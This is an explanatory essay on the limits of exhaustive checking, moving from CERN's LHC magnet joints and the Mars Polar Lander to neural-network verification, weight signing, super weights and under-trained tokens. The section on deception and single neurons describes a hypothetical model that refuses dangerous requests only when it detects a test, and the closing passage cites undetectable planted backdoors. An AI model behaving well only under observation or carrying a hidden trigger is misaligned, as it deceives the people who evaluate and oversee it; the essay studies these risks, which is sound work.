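The cold measurements couldn't reveal such gaps because at 1.9 kelvin the current stays in the cable, and the reading is the same whether the copper around it is whole or broken. The miss rate for this defect was 100%, so the formula N × q × m reduces to N × q. Rowan, Auchmann and colleagues report in *Qualification of the Bypass Continuity of the Main Dipole Magnet Circuits* that when CERN eventually measured the copper of every joint, 5.9% exceeded the acceptance limit. That is about 600 joints, all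 of which had passed the cold check. Most were not dangerous at the energies the LHC was using, but nobody could have known that from the cold readings.

To measure the copper, engineers had to warm the machine until the cables stopped superconducting. But each segment contains many metres of copper, whose own resistance makes a defect harder to detect. In the circuits of the dipoles, the magnets that bend the beams, a typical defect of 50 microohms (millionths of an ohm) adds 2.5% to a segment's resistance at room temperature. In the circuits of the quadrupoles, the magnets that focus the beams, the segments are longer and the same defect adds only 0.5%. A one-degree temperature error changes a quadrupole reading by about 40 microohms, almost as much as the defect.

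Apollonio, Koratzinos and colleagues explain in *Measurement of the Residual Resistivity Ratio of the Bus Bars Copper Stabilizer* that CERN also could not warm the whole ring, because it lacked the facilities to store all the helium. Only five of the eight sectors reached room temperature. The other three reached about 80 degrees above absolute zero, where a typical defect adds only 7 microohms. Koratzinos and colleagues concluded that only the readings from the dipole circuits in the five warm sectors were reliable. Dipole circuits contain a third of the joints, so these readings covered about a fifth of the machine's joints. CERN had no way to measure the copper in the 136 joints of the feedboxes.

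### Estimating the worst remaining joint

To measure a joint precisely, engineers had to cut open the connection between two magnets and measure across 16 centimetres of the joint. They did this for about 2.3% of the joints and repaired the poor ones. The worst had 60 microohms more resistance than a good joint.

Engineers had mostly opened joints in segments with suspicious readings, so the usual formulas for a random sample did not apply. Koratzinos and colleagues argued that in the fifth of the machine with reliable readings, this search would have led engineers to the worst joints. They therefore treated the opened joints as a record of the worst joints in that fifth, and assumed that the other four fifths were similar.

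Koratzinos and colleagues then fitted an exponential curve to the number of opened joints above each level of excess resistance. The curve falls about tenfold for every additional 24 microohms, and predicts 0.8 joints above 60 microohms, 0.1 above 82 and 0.01 above 106. The whole machine is five times as large as the surveyed part, so its predicted numbers are five times as high, with about 0.1 joints above 98 microohms. If the expected number is 0.1, the chance that there are none is about 90%, so they gave 98 microohms, with an uncertainty of about 10, as the upper limit for the worst joint at 90% confidence.

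In practice CERN used 90 microohms. The engineers considered this more realistic than 98, which was higher than the worst fault they had identified could produce. This correction assumed that they knew every way a joint could go wrong, and the sample could not confirm that.

The estimate limited how much current the magnets could safely carry, and therefore the energy of the beams. The LHC was designed for 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam. At 5 TeV, the calculations allowed a defect of 43 microohms in a dipole joint and 41 in a quadrupole joint, if it was all on one side of the joint. At 3.5 TeV, the limits were 76 and 80. Both were still below the estimated 90, but the calculations assumed poor copper, and better copper would add about 10 microohms to each limit. Koratzinos and colleagues also argued that a defect of this size would not be concentrated on one side. If both sides shared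 it, the limits at 3.5 TeV were 120 and 140. They considered 3.5 TeV compatible with the estimate, and the LHC restarted at that energy.

CERN also prepared for another accident. After 2008 it began fitting more and larger relief valves, which would eventually let the machine cope with a helium release twice as large as the one that had done the damage.

In the winter of 2010–11, Apollonio and colleagues measured the quality of the copper in all eight sectors and found it clearly better than the safety calculations had assumed. This was one reason for raising the energy to 4 TeV in 2012. The measurements improved the estimate of how large a gap the machine could tolerate, but they did not show how large the worst gap was.

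#### How good was the estimate?

CERN shut the LHC down in 2013 and opened every joint between magnets. Verweij's *Solved and Remaining Non-Conformities in the Superconducting Circuits* gives the highest excess resistance found on one side of a joint in each sector. In sector 7-8, one of the three sectors that CERN hadn't been able to warm fully, the highest values were 107 microohms in a quadrupole joint and 72 in a dipole joint. In the other seven sectors, no side exceeded 49 microohms.

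The comparison with the estimate is rough because the new measurements covered 8 centimetres instead of 16, and the joint may have been better in 2009, since Verweij (2010) had warned that contacts in the copper could degrade. Still, the worst joint seems to have been worse than the 98 microohms that CERN had given as its 90% limit. The defect was also on one side, which the argument for 3.5 TeV had ruled out for defects of this size. If it was already there in 2010, the LHC ran for three years with a joint beyond the calculated limit. There was presumably no accident because that joint never stopped superconducting at high current.

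A limit at 90% confidence should fail one time in ten even if its assumptions are right, so a single miss doesn't prove that the method was wrong. But the two worst joints came from a sector that had supplied no reliable readings, and the worst one came from a type of circuit that had supplied none anywhere. So the weak point was probably the assumption that the unmeasured four fifths resembled the measured fifth. Measuring the opened joints more carefully could not have tested that assumption.

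### Making the gaps harmless

Running at 7 TeV would have required either knowing the copper's condition far better or making the joints safe whatever its condition. CERN chose the second option and added a bypass to every joint by soldering small copper plates, called shunts, across the places where the copper may have a gap. Tock, Bertinelli and colleagues describe the design in *Consolidation of the LHC Superconducting Circuits*. Each quadrupole joint has two shunts, and each dipole joint has four. The dipole joints get a spare pair because their circuits store about 50 times as much energy.

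The work took until 2014. Tock (2015), in *The SMACC Project*, counts more than 27,000 shunts and more than 400,000 electrical measurements. The plan was to redo about 15% of the joints completely, but technicians had to redo 30%, some because of high resistance and others because they were too misshapen for a shunt. Because the repairs carried their own risk (16 joints overheated), the procedure included measurements before and after each step. Once the shunts were in place, the highest excess resistance was about 1 microohm, according to Verweij.

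CERN then tested the repair under the conditions of the failure. In the procedure Rowan and colleagues describe, engineers hold a circuit at about 20 degrees above absolute zero, just too warm for superconductivity, so current has to pass through the copper. They then send a large current through the circuit and let it decay as it would in an emergency. In April 2013, before the repair, such a test set off runaway heating in a bad joint in one sector, and the protection system cut the current before it did any measurable damage. After the repair, engineers ran about 150 tests on all the main dipole circuits, at up to 11,100 amperes, the current for 6.5 TeV, and no joint showed runaway heating. The LHC began running at 6.5 TeV per beam in 2015.

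This test covered every dipole joint and, unlike the cold measurement, produced the condition in which a gap does harm. Before fitting the shunts, CERN had to show that none of more than 10,000 joints had a dangerous gap in a hard-to-reach place. A joint with sound shunts was safe even if it had a gap, so CERN could check the shunts instead, and technicians could measure each one as they fitted it.

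### Failures without a defective part

Checking the LHC joint by joint made sense because one bad joint is enough to cause an accident. In other accidents, no part is faulty. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who called safety a system property, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost during its landing in December 1999. According to the most likely explanation, its legs unfolded as planned high above the ground, and the jolt made the sensors in them briefly signal a touchdown, which is normal for such sensors. The software was supposed to shut off the engines after a touchdown, and its written requirements did not include ignoring a signal from the unfolding legs, so it shut the engines off about 40 metres above the surface.

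The legs, the sensors and the software all met their specifications. An inspector who tested each one perfectly would have passed them all, and the formula for surviving defects would have given zero because q was zero. The fault was in how the parts interacted and in a specification that did not account for that interaction.

The inspector can find such a fault by testing parts in combination, but there are many more combinations than parts, and she has to test them all. A machine with 10,170 parts has about 52 million pairs and 175 billion groups of three. A neural network with a billion weights has about 500 million billion pairs.

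## Can a neural network be checked on every possible input?

Running a neural network on an input tests its weights together, so a tester who tries every input doesn't have to consider pairs or triples of parts. The set of inputs only has to be small enough to run through, as it is for Dijkstra's multiplier with 8-digit factors. This is possible for some networks that control machines, because they take just a few numbers as input.

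### Rounding the inputs to a grid

ACAS Xu is a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers first computed a table of the best advice for millions of situations, but the table took up two gigabytes, too much for practical flight hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks that approximate the table and take up 2.4 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It takes five numbers as input: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

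Each of these five measurements can take any value within a range, so nobody can test every combination. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, made the number of combinations finite by rounding each measurement to the nearest value in the table before the network receives it. For example, a speed of 160 feet per second becomes 150, and an angle of 5 degrees becomes 9. The table has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each of the two aircraft, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs.

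Jia and Rinard trained two networks of their own because the developers of the original networks could not release the training data. Running the smaller network on all 860,672 inputs took 0.38 seconds on one processor core, and the larger one took 0.87 seconds. With the complete list of outputs, a tester can check any rule about what the network should advise in a given situation. One rule, about a nearby aircraft, covers only 60 of the inputs, and checking those took 0.002 seconds. An existing verification program needed 171 seconds to check the same rule on the larger network, although its result would also cover all the unrounded inputs.

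Enumeration gives an exact result, which is unusual. Computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which the program adds its terms. Many verification programs ignore these floating-point errors to save time, and Jia and Rinard mention one that occasionally reported failures that did not exist. When enumerating inputs, the tester records what the program actually outputs, including rounding errors. But she has to run the same program that the aircraft will use, or an accurate simulation of it. If the aircraft's computer adds the terms in a different order, she has to repeat the test there.

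Rounding does not change inputs at the grid points, where Jia and Rinard's networks agreed with the table 96.9% and 98.5% of the time. Between grid points, the network gives advice for a situation slightly different from the real one, with angles off by up to 4.5 degrees. Jia and Rinard considered this acceptable because the table, used with the same kind of rounding, had given effective advice in earlier simulations, but they did not simulate flights with their own networks.

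Exhaustive checking is feasible only when there are few possible inputs. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 2^784 possible versions, a number with 237 digits.

### Checking the network together with the aircraft

Even if every output follows the rules, the drone may still collide with another aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) points out that most earlier research had proved properties of single outputs, such as that the network orders a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But the system issues new advice every second, and each piece of advice changes where the drone will be when the system issues the next. The network could order a turn whenever the rule requires one, and the drone could still crash because the turn came too late or because the network reversed it a few seconds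 later. As with the Mars lander, the failure comes from an interaction that the rules for single outputs do not describe.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and divided all such states into small cells. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks on rounded versions of those positions to see whether they would have given the advice that led into the cell. They repeated this, second by second, until no earlier positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In the second case, they had found an encounter that begins at a safe distance and ends in a collision with the system working throughout.

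The researchers favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. The rounded system still failed, so they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also happened with the original, unrounded networks. With tighter limits on the drone's speed, they could prove that the rounded system was safe.

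### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs without rounding them. The leading programs calculate the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, and split the problem into smaller ones when the ranges are too wide.

Consider a network with two neurons and one input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1. The sum in the first neuron is x, and in the second it is −x. Both neurons apply the usual ReLU rule, which replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the total of the two activations. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

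Each activation lies between 0 and 1, so their total lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the claim. A total of 2 would require both activations to be 1, which cannot happen because the first neuron reaches 1 only if x is 1 and the second only if x is −1.

So we split the inputs at zero. If x is zero or more, the second activation is 0 and the first is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first activation is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so this proves the claim.

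If the claim had been that the output never exceeds 0.8, the split would have led to a counterexample. For positive x the output is x, so an input of 0.9 disproves the claim.

The same procedure works for larger networks. Once we fix whether each neuron passes its sum on or outputs zero, the network becomes a linear formula that standard algorithms can handle efficiently. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how Reluplex, an early verification program, splits on a neuron by creating two new problems, one for each case.

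The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that calculating with ranges can lead to "stupid mistakes" when the ranges are far too wide, but says it works well in practice. These mistakes cannot lead to a proof of a false claim, because the calculated range always contains the true one. They may, however, leave a true claim unproved.

### How hard is the worst case?

Splitting on a neuron doubles the number of cases, so a network with n neurons can require 2^n cases. For an original ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the 860,672 grid points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) still proved several properties of these networks, because their program could leave many of the neurons unsplit.

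They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no such program is fast for every network. If someone gives you an input that might break a rule, you can check it by running the network once. But finding such an input, or showing that there is none, can be as hard as solving a large family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. One such puzzle gives you a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on", and you must find a setting that meets them all. For any such puzzle, one can build a ReLU network that breaks its rule only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast for all networks would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly.

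If a network does break a rule, a developer may want to know how often. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) shows that counting the inputs that break a rule is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Counting these inputs is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, since a correct count also answers that question. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that listing all the regions where a rule holds is similarly hard. Their method uses sampling to produce an underestimate of the safe regions, with a statistical guarantee. So even a developer with full access to a network may have to use sampling to estimate its failure rate.

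### What verification programs could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets. Parameters are a network's weights and the constants that its neurons add.

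| Problem set | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows a rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
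| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | Label survives rewording | 418 | 662 | 0 |

In 2017, some of the ACAS Xu problems took days or were never finished, but in 2026 three programs solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. This progress came despite verification being hard in the worst case. Four programs even solved all 100 of the competition's networks built from switch puzzles, which had up to 100 switches.

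The 94% does not show that 94% of real problems are solvable, because the main track contained only problem sets that at least half the participants had voted for. Most problems also covered only a tiny region of the possible inputs. For VGGNet16, the largest network, each problem was to determine whether limited changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph could change the label. A proof covers only slightly altered versions of that photograph. The competition included some networks that had to be safe over their entire input range, but these had only two to six inputs.

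The type of network matters as much as its size. The vision transformers have two or three layers and use a simplified version of the design behind today's language models. They have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN left 39% of their verification problems unsolved.

A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but some of them may be wrong. ACT had ten incorrect results on other problem sets, and the designers of the vision transformer set had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. They warn that the set may therefore fail to expose programs that "prove" false claims. Even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, and another program had 94. Verification programs have bugs, so there is some chance that a reported proof has missed a failure. The organisers would eventually like programs to output proofs that can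 be checked independently.

#### When a counterexample depends on the computer

Floating-point errors also caused trouble in the competition. Suppose a rule requires an output to stay below 1, and a program calculates 1.00001 for some input. On another computer, the same input might give 0.99999. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, but then one program could prove that no input broke the rule while another presented an input that counted as breaking it only because of the tolerance. The organisers could have had to accept both answers.

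In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed version of one standard program. The input had to meet the conditions exactly, but they allowed the output a tolerance of 0.0001. A counterexample that broke the rule only with this tolerance earned points but did not count against programs that had proved the rule. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the standard program makes rounding errors too. Whether the network breaks the rule in such borderline cases depends on the computer that runs it.

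### Why a language model has too many inputs

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible prompts of ten tokens. A tester who could run a billion prompts per second would finish all three-token prompts in about 12 days, but would need about 3 × 10^33 years to finish all ten-token prompts. Real prompts often contain thousands of tokens. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so running each prompt once would not be enough.

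Rounding worked for the drone because the best advice at 160 feet per second is usually also the best advice at 150. This isn't true of prompts. "How do I make this poison?" and "How do I make this poison harmless?" differ by one word but need very different answers. A developer can still shrink the set of inputs by restricting what the system accepts, which a later section discusses.

The safeNLP problems in the competition are an attempt to let a verifier cover many prompts at once, as it does with images. One concern is that a chatbot should recognise when a user asks whether it is human, however the user words the question. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to convert every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contained all the versions. The verifier had to prove that a small network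 gives every point in the box the same label.

In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN found a point that the network mislabels. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, so these networks may work better than the result suggests. Even when a box is proved to contain no such point, a user may choose a wording that falls outside it. The proof also covers only the small, 4,000-parameter network, not the much larger language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

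### No formula for "harmful"

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need an exact statement of what to prove. For ACAS Xu, the statement can be that whenever the five inputs lie in certain ranges, the score for one kind of advice is better than the other four scores. A computer can test this for any output by comparing the numbers.

Nobody has written a comparable definition of a harmful answer. A list of forbidden phrases would be exact, but a model could give the same dangerous instructions in other words. The same paragraph about a poison's lethal dose may help a doctor or a murderer, so it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether the answer is harmful.

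A developer could train a second network to rate answers for harm, and try to prove that no answer ever gets a rating above some threshold. That claim would be exact, but it would cover only the ratings, so the proof could hold even if the second network rated some harmful answers as harmless. Showing that the second network never makes this mistake would again require a definition of harm.

Developers can exactly specify narrower failure modes, such as a model outputting a particular password. A proof that the model never does this would be useful, but it would not rule out the model spelling the password backwards.

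### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

When a specification exists but there are too many inputs to try, understanding how a network works can shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on very small transformers, the type of network that language models use. Each had one layer and learned to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. On average, the 151 transformers they trained were right for 99.92% of inputs. Trying every input on one transformer took about 2^47, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations.

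The researchers then worked out from the weights how these transformers find the largest of the four numbers. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how strongly each part of the input affects the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies whatever gets the most attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

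Gross and colleagues used this explanation to work out which inputs need checking. They replaced the full set of inputs with simpler sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are fewer than 64^3, or about 262,000, ways to choose these three. If a network passes a strict enough test on the simple sequences that correspond to an input, it must also be right on that input. The proof needed about 34 million operations, and trying every input would have taken about four million times as many.

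In exchange, the guarantee became weaker. The explanation leaves out some small effects, such as the influence of a number's position, and the proof has to assume that these always lower accuracy as much as possible. The proof therefore guarantees an average accuracy of only 95.3%, which allows for 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. The true number was about 13,000. A shorter proof that relied more heavily on the explanation took only 2 million operations, but it guaranteed just 70% accuracy.

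A tester could get a bound like 95.3% with much less computation by sampling. By the zero-failure formula, 63 random inputs without a mistake would be enough at 95% confidence. The proof's advantage is certainty, but it still only bounds a failure rate.

The guarantee may weaken much further in larger models. Gross and colleagues found that the unexplained effects were small in practice, but a proof that doesn't establish how they combine must assume they all push towards the wrong answer. These worst-case errors grow quickly from one part of a network to the next. Large language models have dozens of layers, and even in a one-layer network, a cruder way of handling the errors reduced one guarantee from 63% to almost zero.

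*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations of neural networks. A program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates the highest accuracy it can guarantee for the network. A more faithful explanation generally gives a higher guarantee or a shorter proof. Researchers can therefore use the method even when the guarantee is too weak for a certificate, but they first need an explanation of what the weights do. The paper cites further work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

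## Can a model's weights be cleared one at a time?

Whether an inspector can clear a model by checking its weights one at a time depends on the failure mode. Weights seem ideal for exhaustive verification because the weight file contains all of them and an inspector can read each one exactly.

### What an exact comparison certifies

Suppose a hospital has tested a model and wants to be sure that the copy it runs next month is the same. The failure mode is that some weight has changed since the test. Each weight can be checked for this on its own, by comparing it with the corresponding weight in the tested copy.

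The hospital can check for changes without keeping a second copy of the file. A cryptographic hash function computes a short number, called a hash, from the whole file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 256 binary digits, and changing one digit anywhere in the file almost certainly changes the hash. Two different files could share a hash, but there are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256. If today's hash matches the one from the day of the test, the hospital can treat every weight as unchanged.

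An attacker who replaces the file could also replace a hash stored beside it. Developers therefore add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, publishes a format in which one signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes. The list can include configuration files as well as weights. NVIDIA uses this format to sign all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue.

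A file can change after a check, so one comparison is not enough. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature before every use, including when someone uploads the model or selects it for deployment. It lists ways to tamper with a model between training and use, and expects this practice to prevent most of them.

But none of this shows that the reference copy was safe. If the tested model gives out poison recipes, every exact copy will too, and each will have a valid signature. Google (2023) acknowledges that signing "cannot answer every question" that users have about a model. To find failures that were there from the start, the inspector has to judge the weights with nothing to compare them to.

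### Two weights that are harmless apart

Suppose a network has one input x and two weights. The first weight, w1, multiplies the input, and the second, w2, multiplies the result, so the output is y = w2 × w1 × x. The input is always 1, and the failure mode is an output above zero.

| w1 | w2 | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Safe |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Safe |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Fails |

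An inspector who judges each weight separately needs a list of acceptable values for w1 and another for w2. She must put 1 on the w1 list and −1 on the w2 list to pass the first safe network, then add −1 to the w1 list and 1 to the w2 list to pass the second. Both lists now contain both values, so she will also pass the two networks that fail.

More precise measurement can't help, since she already knows both numbers exactly. She could multiply them, but then she would be checking the pair instead of each weight.

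Whatever her lists contain, she will pass every combination of a value from the first list with a value from the second. Mathematicians call this set of combinations a Cartesian product. A check is sound if it never passes a network that fails, and complete if it passes every safe network. Separate checks that are both sound and complete pass exactly the safe networks, so they can exist only if the safe networks form a Cartesian product. If they do, the lists that make up the product are the checks she needs.

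A box of fuses meets this condition for blown fuses, because the box is good exactly when every fuse is intact. The joints of the LHC met it for overheating at the working current, because the machine was safe from that fault if every joint's resistance was below the maximum.

The weights of larger networks usually can't be cleared one at a time, because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and supports the label "cat", and another responds to dogs and supports the label "dog". If you swap the two neurons along with all their weights, the network gives the same answers as before. A check that passes every correct network must therefore pass both versions. If it checks each weight separately, it must also pass a mixture with the incoming weights of one version and the outgoing weights of the other, which labels every cat a dog.

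### What a stricter rule costs

An inspector can keep her check sound if she accepts that it will reject some safe networks. For the two-weight network, she could require that w1 is not negative and w2 is not positive, so the output can't be above zero. But this rule rejects every safe network with a negative w1 and a positive w2, such as (−1, 1).

The number of safe networks rejected by a rule that checks each weight separately can grow quickly with the number of weights. Suppose a network multiplies 31 weights, each of them 1 or −1, and fails if the product has the wrong sign. Half of the possible settings, about a billion, are safe. Changing any one weight flips the sign, so a rule that allows both values for even one weight can't be sound. A sound rule therefore has to fix all 31 weights, and it passes only one of the billion or so safe networks.

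Stricter rules can still be useful for simple properties. A lender might want to certify that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if everything else stays the same. In a ReLU network with no negative weights, raising an input can't lower any activation, so it can't lower the score. The inspector can certify this by checking the sign of each weight, in any order.

The rule that no weight may be negative also excludes some networks whose output never falls as the input rises. For example, a network that multiplies its input by −1, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by −1 again has this property, yet both its weights are negative. A developer may accept this, since they can train a network to obey the rule from the start and check whether it still predicts well. However, nobody knows a rule about individual weights that would ensure a language model never gives a harmful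 answer and still let it be useful.

### Deception and single neurons

Checking neurons instead of weights runs into the same problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a researcher giving his personal view discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. He imagines someone who reasons that a single neuron can't be deceptive and so analyses the model one neuron at a time. He calls this approach "extremely bad" because deception "lives in how the components interact".

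Suppose a model has one neuron that responds to signs of a test, another that responds to dangerous requests, and a third that makes the model refuse. In an honest model, the neuron for dangerous requests activates the one for refusal. In a deceptive model, the refusal neuron might activate only if the neuron for tests is active too. An inspector who studied the three neurons separately could find the same three in both models.

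She can't find the difference just by reading the weight that connects the test neuron to the refusal neuron. To interpret a value of 0.7 there, she would need to know what the two neurons respond to, which depends on thousands of earlier weights. Real neurons are harder to interpret than these because most of them help to represent several features at once (superposition).

According to the post, a model can be cleared piece by piece only if the pieces are simple and cannot work together to produce a bad outcome. Neurons meet only the first requirement. Each one follows a simple rule, but its activity is correlated with that of other neurons and with its own activity on other inputs.

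### Removing one part at a time

An inspector can account for interactions between weights by setting one weight to zero, running the model and seeing what changes. This measures how much the model's behaviour on the tested inputs depends on that weight when the others are unchanged, but it does not show whether the weight can cause the failure.

Suppose a network adds two weights and fails if the output is above zero. If both weights are 1, the output is 2. Removing either one leaves an output of 1, which is still a failure, so an inspector looking for the weight responsible would clear both.

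If the weights are 1 and −1, the output is 0 and the network is safe. Removing the second weight raises the output to 1 and causes a failure. That weight was preventing the failure, so it isn't a defect.

The result also depends on the inputs. If a model fails on one prompt in a million and the inspector uses 1,000 prompts, she will probably see no failure before or after she removes a weight. Even if she tests every weight, she has only sampled the inputs, so the limits on what failure-free tests can show still apply.

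To catch cases like the first one, she has to remove weights in pairs. At a million removals a second on a single prompt, testing a billion weights individually would take 17 minutes, but testing their roughly 5 × 10^17 pairs would take about 16,000 years.

A model has fewer neurons than weights, so removing neurons is more practical. A model with 350,000 neurons has about 61 billion pairs, and testing them all would take 17 hours at the same speed. Testing every group of three would take more than 200 years, and a failure may involve far more than three neurons.

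### Weights that a model cannot do without

Some weights matter a great deal on their own. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. The model's average score on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, and the model wrote gibberish. When they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest of the other weights, the score fell only to 69%.

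The intact model predicted "cold" after "Summer is hot. Winter is", with 81% probability. Without that one weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight, and found at most six in any model they examined. They ran a prompt through the model, looked for an abnormally large activation, and traced it to the weight that produced it. Then they removed that weight and repeated the search until the large activations had mostly gone. They did not test the removal of every weight in turn, so they could have missed important weights that work in another way.

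Even a super weight depends on other weights. It multiplies an activation that is already large, and the resulting activation persists through the later layers whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored that resulting activation, the average score recovered to about 50%.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight cut accuracy on a set of four-choice questions from 80% to 26%, about the same as guessing. In five other models, removing the two largest weights from the type of layer where super weights occur had no measurable effect. One of these models had larger top weights than a model that did collapse, so a weight's value alone does not show whether the model depends on it. The five unaffected models may still have super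 weights, because the researchers chose the weights by size and did not look for large activations.

They also tried training a few weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Training 4,096 of the largest weights in a small model lowered its accuracy from 61% to 26%, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised it to 64%. They suggest that changing the important weights alone disrupts their relation to the weights around them. The comparison with random weights comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

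Larger parts can be critical too. Some models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal to such models.

Damage to a single super weight can make a model lose its general ability to write and answer questions, much as one bad joint caused a failure at the LHC. This is not evidence that a specific fault, such as a willingness to explain how to make a poison, depends on a single weight. A developer who clears a model's six super weights still has billions of other weights to check.

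### Checking every token in the vocabulary

Researchers have checked almost every token in a language model's vocabulary for one narrow failure mode, which is that the token barely appeared in the model's training data.

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately from training the model, often using different text. A string that is common in that text may become a token but be almost absent from the training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Such a token can make a model produce garbled or invented text, and may help users get around its safeguards.

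Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, look for under-trained tokens in two steps. A model stores a row of weights for each token and uses that row whenever the token appears in a text. In many models, training gradually shrinks the rows of tokens that don't appear, so a row close to zero is suspicious. Land and Bartolo first rank the tokens by a measure of this kind. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

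To find out how many under-trained tokens this shortcut misses, they ran the second step on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, an open model with a vocabulary of 50,280. The full check confirmed 191 under-trained tokens. The shortcut tested 993 tokens and found 175 of the 191, or 178 according to a table in the same paper. It therefore missed 7–8% of them while testing 2% as many tokens as the full check. Testing 993 tokens chosen at random would have found about four.

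The check works token by token because it tests whether training developed each token's own row. A vocabulary has no under-trained tokens exactly when every token passes, so the product condition holds.

For the other 49,384 tokens, the full check establishes that OLMo can repeat each one with a probability of at least 1% on at least one of the prompts. This threshold is low, and Land and Bartolo say that tokens that pass can still cause incorrect behaviour. The check can also wrongly flag a token that marks the beginning of a text, which may be very familiar to the model as an input but fail because the model never has to write it.

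The check leaves out tokens that contain only part of a character and tokens that ordinary text never produces, because the automatic prompts don't suit either kind. It also does not cover combinations of tokens. The tested tokens form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a request for a poison recipe can consist entirely of tokens that the model handles well individually.

A developer can still block the 191 tokens or train the model on them, and then repeat the check on the new version. In the other models Land and Bartolo tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

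### A limit from cryptography

A program that analyses all the weights together, rather than inspecting parts separately, can still miss hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that in some models a dishonest developer can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect, even with access to every weight.

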